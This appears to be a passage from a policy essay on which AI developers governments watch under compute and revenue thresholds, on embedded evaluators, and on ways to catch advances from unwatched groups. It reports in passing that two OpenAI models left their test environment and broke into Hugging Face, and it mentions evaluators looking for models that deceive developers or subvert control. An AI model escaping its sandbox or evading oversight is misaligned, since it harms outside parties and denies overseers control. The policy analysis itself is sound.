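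Most of these figures are shares, and you can't convert a share into a rate without knowing how often advances occur. If 10 percent of advances come from unwatched groups, u is 0.001 when an advance comes once a century and 0.1 when one comes every year.

Measuring u directly would require listing the watched groups before each advance and counting the decisive advances that other groups made over a known period. Even a perfect count might not help much, because such advances are rare. Suppose that no unwatched group made a decisive advance in AI in the 14 years after 2012. The chance of this would be 76 percent if the true rate were 0.02 a year, and still 6 percent if it were 0.2. So 14 years without one are weak evidence even against a rate ten times as high as the one in the example.

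## What monitoring of known developers would miss

A government that wants to oversee AI has to decide which developers to watch. Most lawmakers have done this by setting a minimum amount of training compute, a minimum revenue, or both. These thresholds cover nearly all the companies behind the AI advances of 2026. Whether officials would learn in time about an advance from anyone else depends on how it arrives.

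### How the laws choose whom to cover

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses *systemic risk*, which brings stricter duties. Developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission once they reach that amount or can reasonably foresee reaching it, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example because of its abilities or the number of businesses using it.

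The threshold dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

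California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the law's definitions, which CounselStack reproduces, a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

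Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must provide a simpler report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

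*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment aligned the act's revenue test with California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the two states also use the same compute threshold. The act exempts New York's colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

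Frontier developers of any size must report a *critical safety incident* to New York within 72 hours of learning of it. A dangerous new ability that has not yet hurt anyone does not by itself count as an incident, because the definition covers only deaths, injuries and other actual harm, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

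California's lawmakers knew that their list might become too short. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's technology department must therefore review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027 (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can adopt them (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly.

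The US Congress had passed none of its three serious AI proposals by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

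Earlier House drafts suggest which developers such laws would cover. A June draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set duties by a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress keeps to that approach, a federal law would let officials see much more of the companies they already watch but wouldn't add many new ones.

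### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary arrangements provide for closer oversight than the laws do, but they cover even fewer companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models did not sign the accord.

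Anthropic went further in October by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders should understand the company's systems about as well as the company does, but that it can't make everything public. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its publications. But the company can require the team to remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

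METR's first results show that this kind of access can reveal a lot, but that the public may wait months for the findings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

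OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules on what the groups may study, where they work and when they can publish. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

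Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of the promise.

### Four ways an advance could arrive

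The table compares how soon people outside the responsible group would probably learn about four kinds of advance under the arrangements that exist now.

| What happens | Who outside would notice first | When | What the EU and state laws would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known developer's model gains an unexpected ability | Evaluators working inside the company | During training or internal use, if someone tests for that ability | A report by the time of release, and summaries of internal risks about every three months |
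| A fast follower builds a strong model below the thresholds | Anyone who tests new models | Within days or weeks of release | Basic EU paperwork, and the Commission could designate the model later; nothing from the states |
| A university publishes a method and a leading company scales it up | Specialists who read the paper | At publication, though its importance may not be clear until the company tries it | A report on the company's finished model |
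| A new approach works with very little computing | Possibly nobody | When the group demonstrates or releases a system, or when the system does harm | Almost nothing before then |

Current arrangements work best when a known developer's model gains an unexpected ability, as happened with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Even then, the laws depend mainly on what the company looks for and reports. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The EU's power to demand information took effect the following month.

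Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators inside a company have a better chance of finding such a problem, and the SAFE AI Act would create a similar chance at companies that have not invited evaluators in. But evaluators with a narrow assignment could still miss an unexpected ability. For example, a team studying deception may have no reason to test whether the model has become good at designing viruses.

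The thresholds matter more for a fast follower. Training DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 40 percent of the EU's compute threshold and 4 percent of California's and New York's, so neither state would have required a report. Someone who tested R1 on the day of its release could have learned more about its abilities than either state law would have revealed. A follower that exceeds the states' compute threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must still give them a short report on each model and prompt notice of any critical incident.

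When a leading company takes up a university's method, the laws apply to the step that makes the method powerful. New York's exemption for university research makes little difference here, because few universities could afford 10^26 operations. Officials would probably lack time to prepare. Four years passed between the first paper on attention and the first GPT model, but a careful reader would have had to pick the idea out from thousands of other papers. Evaluators inside the company could see which methods its researchers had started testing on large models, a much shorter list.

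The laws would help least with a new approach that needs little computing. Byrnes's guess for a brain-like AI, 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of the American ones. Lowering the thresholds might not be enough. The California and New York laws cover only a *foundation model*, which they define partly as one trained on a broad data set. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did with Go, might not meet that definition however much computing it used.

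### The case for watching the known developers

Officials who concentrate on a few companies can examine each one closely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. If the EU divided its 36 evaluators among five companies, each company would get about seven. If the same staff had to follow 2,000 small groups, each evaluator would be responsible for more than 50.

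Regulation also costs small groups proportionally more. A $1 million annual compliance program would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but a fifth of the budget of a laboratory that spends $5 million a year. California added a revenue test for this reason, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises a different concern, that each state will adopt its own definition of the frontier and developers will have to comply with all of them.

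If most new ideas need a large company's computers to reach their full effect, watching the large companies covers most of the danger, wherever the ideas came from. In the invented example of the two rates, assuming that four-fifths of outside ideas need frontier-scale computing cuts the chance that an unwatched group comes first from 12 percent to about 2 percent.

In 2023 the researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown wrote that better methods let more people reach a given level of ability, but also let the richest developers reach a higher one. So the richest will usually encounter a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some warning.

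All of this depends on computing remaining important. If it does, the remaining 2 percent in the example may be a reasonable risk in return for close supervision of the rest. If Byrnes is right, the richest developers might not come first, and officials would get no warning from them. Even with a narrow list, officials could watch five companies closely and spend a small part of their budget on testing new models from other developers.

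### Whether training compute is the right measure

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and ability is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Developers can also improve a model after training, for instance by letting it use software tools. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and combine compute with other signs of risk.

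Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as a first filter that year. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler agreed that compute is a poor measure of danger. They wanted regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, and then to base any restrictions on what they found. On that view, harmless models above the threshold are less of a problem than models below it that may be dangerous, because nobody examines the models below it.

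Reasoning models made the problem harder. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that a model's ability increasingly depends on how much compute it uses while answering, which a limit on training does not measure. If the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, as a source cited by Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American thresholds, could perform like an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^26, above them.

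California and New York have dealt with part of this by counting the computing used for reinforcement learning, which is how developers train models to reason. They do not count the computing a model uses to answer. This omission may matter little to a regulator who cares only about the ranking of developers, which may not change much because the largest models also benefit from thinking longer. A small group may also be unable to afford many long answers, since each one costs money. But a regulator who worries about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to design a weapon, needs to know how many models can reach it at a price people will pay.

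A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as computing gets cheaper. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this scope creep. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expected a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a rule would keep the workload steady, but after a few years it would stop covering models of a given ability, even if they were as dangerous as before.

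### Regulating companies instead of models

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law apply to whole companies instead of individual models, for example once a company's yearly spending on AI research passed some amount. Many of the risks come from what a company does internally, such as how it protects its models from theft and uses them in its own research. A company's total spending is also less sensitive to changes in method. If developers move computing from pretraining to reasoning, each model's training compute may fall while the company's budget stays the same.

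California and New York have taken a step in this direction by adding revenue to their compute test. Spending would better identify a serious research effort early, since a well-funded company can spend years on research before it has a product to sell. But revenue is easier to check and is a more direct measure of who can afford to comply.

Company-based rules would help officials most with unexpected abilities in known developers' models and with new methods that large companies adopt, because the rules could cover research long before a company had a finished model. They would do little about a small group with a cheap approach, which would fall below any spending threshold high enough to spare ordinary startups. A defender of the proposal could answer that no rule based on size will find such a group, and that the country should have at least one rule that works well for the other cases.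 I think this is right, but it means something else has to cover the small groups.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, most of it at a research center near Baghdad, and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret program to enrich uranium, and had done some of the work in other buildings at the same center.

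One of its main methods used *calutrons*, machines that send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the rest, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Manhattan Project and then abandoned calutrons for cheaper methods. Few experts expected anyone to use calutrons again.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations gave inspectors much broader powers there. That June they photographed trucks hauling calutron parts away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear work, including some research that uses no nuclear material, and must let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and collect dust and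 other samples there.

The inspectors had properly done their assigned job of checking the list, which did not include asking whether it was complete. A regulator who examines only developers above a threshold has the same limitation. The calutrons also show the risk of watching only the methods that leaders consider promising, since a group with different resources or motives may choose another one.

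The comparison with Iraq fails in several ways. Iraq's program employed thousands of people and needed big buildings and a lot of electricity, so it resembles a large developer working in secret more than a small group with a clever idea. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium years later, but an algorithm leaves no such physical trace. The inspectors also knew which material they were looking for, and nobody has an equally clear test for an AI method that will become dangerous. Calutrons could have been put on a list of things to check because they were an old idea with a published history, but nobody can list a method that hasn't been thought of yet. Finally, the decisive inspections followed a military defeat, so they are a poor model for overseeing university laboratories.

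### Casting a wider net

Governments could ask cloud companies to report customers who rent large amounts of computing. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, for foreign customers training large models. These reports could reveal a well-funded newcomer before it released anything. But they would also give the government information about businesses' private work, and they would not cover companies that own their chips.

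Satellite photographs and electricity use can help find large companies that own their chips. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 of them to finish 10^26 operations in 100 days, which would require a large data center that is hard to hide. But a single server with eight such chips could complete the 2 × 10^22 operations in Byrnes's guess in 72 days. Tracking data centers is therefore a good way to find more large developers, but it works very poorly for small ones. It also does not show what the computers are used for.

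Specialists could follow the research literature to find promising ideas while they are still cheap to test, but most of their alarms would be false. If 2,000 groups together produce one decisive advance every 50 years, a review that recognizes nine out of ten such advances but wrongly flags 1 percent of the groups each year would raise 20 false alarms a year, or 1,000 for each decisive advance. If a team could check each alarm for $100,000 by trying the method on somewhat larger models, the false alarms would cost only $2 million a year. The greater risk may be that researchers would publish less if they expected a visit from the government afterward. A review would also miss anything a group had kept secret.

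Another possibility is to test every model that is released, regardless of who made it. This is the most direct way to find a fast follower, and it doesn't require guessing which groups matter. The volume is manageable if a quick test comes first. The models that Mertens and colleagues studied came out at about 27 a month. But testers look for abilities they already know about, and the results come after release, when nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

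In November 2025, members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban both training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research likely to make AI more capable or efficient. The research ban addresses a weakness in compute limits, since Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the methods in his catalog.

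A treaty restricting AI research is the only alternative meant to stop a small group before it finds a cheap approach. It would also be by far the most burdensome. Governments would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study, enforce that decision in universities and private homes, and give up medical and scientific advances that depended on better AI. Nearly every capable country would need to join, and checking that nobody was thinking about algorithms would be much harder than counting chips. Supporters accept these burdens because they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but people who consider that unlikely have little reason to.

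Society can prepare for surprises without knowing who will cause them. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that controlling who develops dangerous abilities gets harder as they become cheaper, so people should also work on avoiding, withstanding and recovering from the harm. Repairing old software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and making sure hospitals can run without their computers would all help, whether the threat came from a famous company or an unknown group. These measures are expensive, and the organizations that pay for them may never see the benefit. They would also offer little protection against a superintelligence that could find ways around them.

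Defenders can prepare better when they have warning. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies before others had anything like it, so the companies' engineers had a chance to repair software. The British estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in computer security suggests roughly how long that head start lasts. If the ability first appeared in a group nobody was watching, defenders would have no head start and would have to rely on repairs they had already made.
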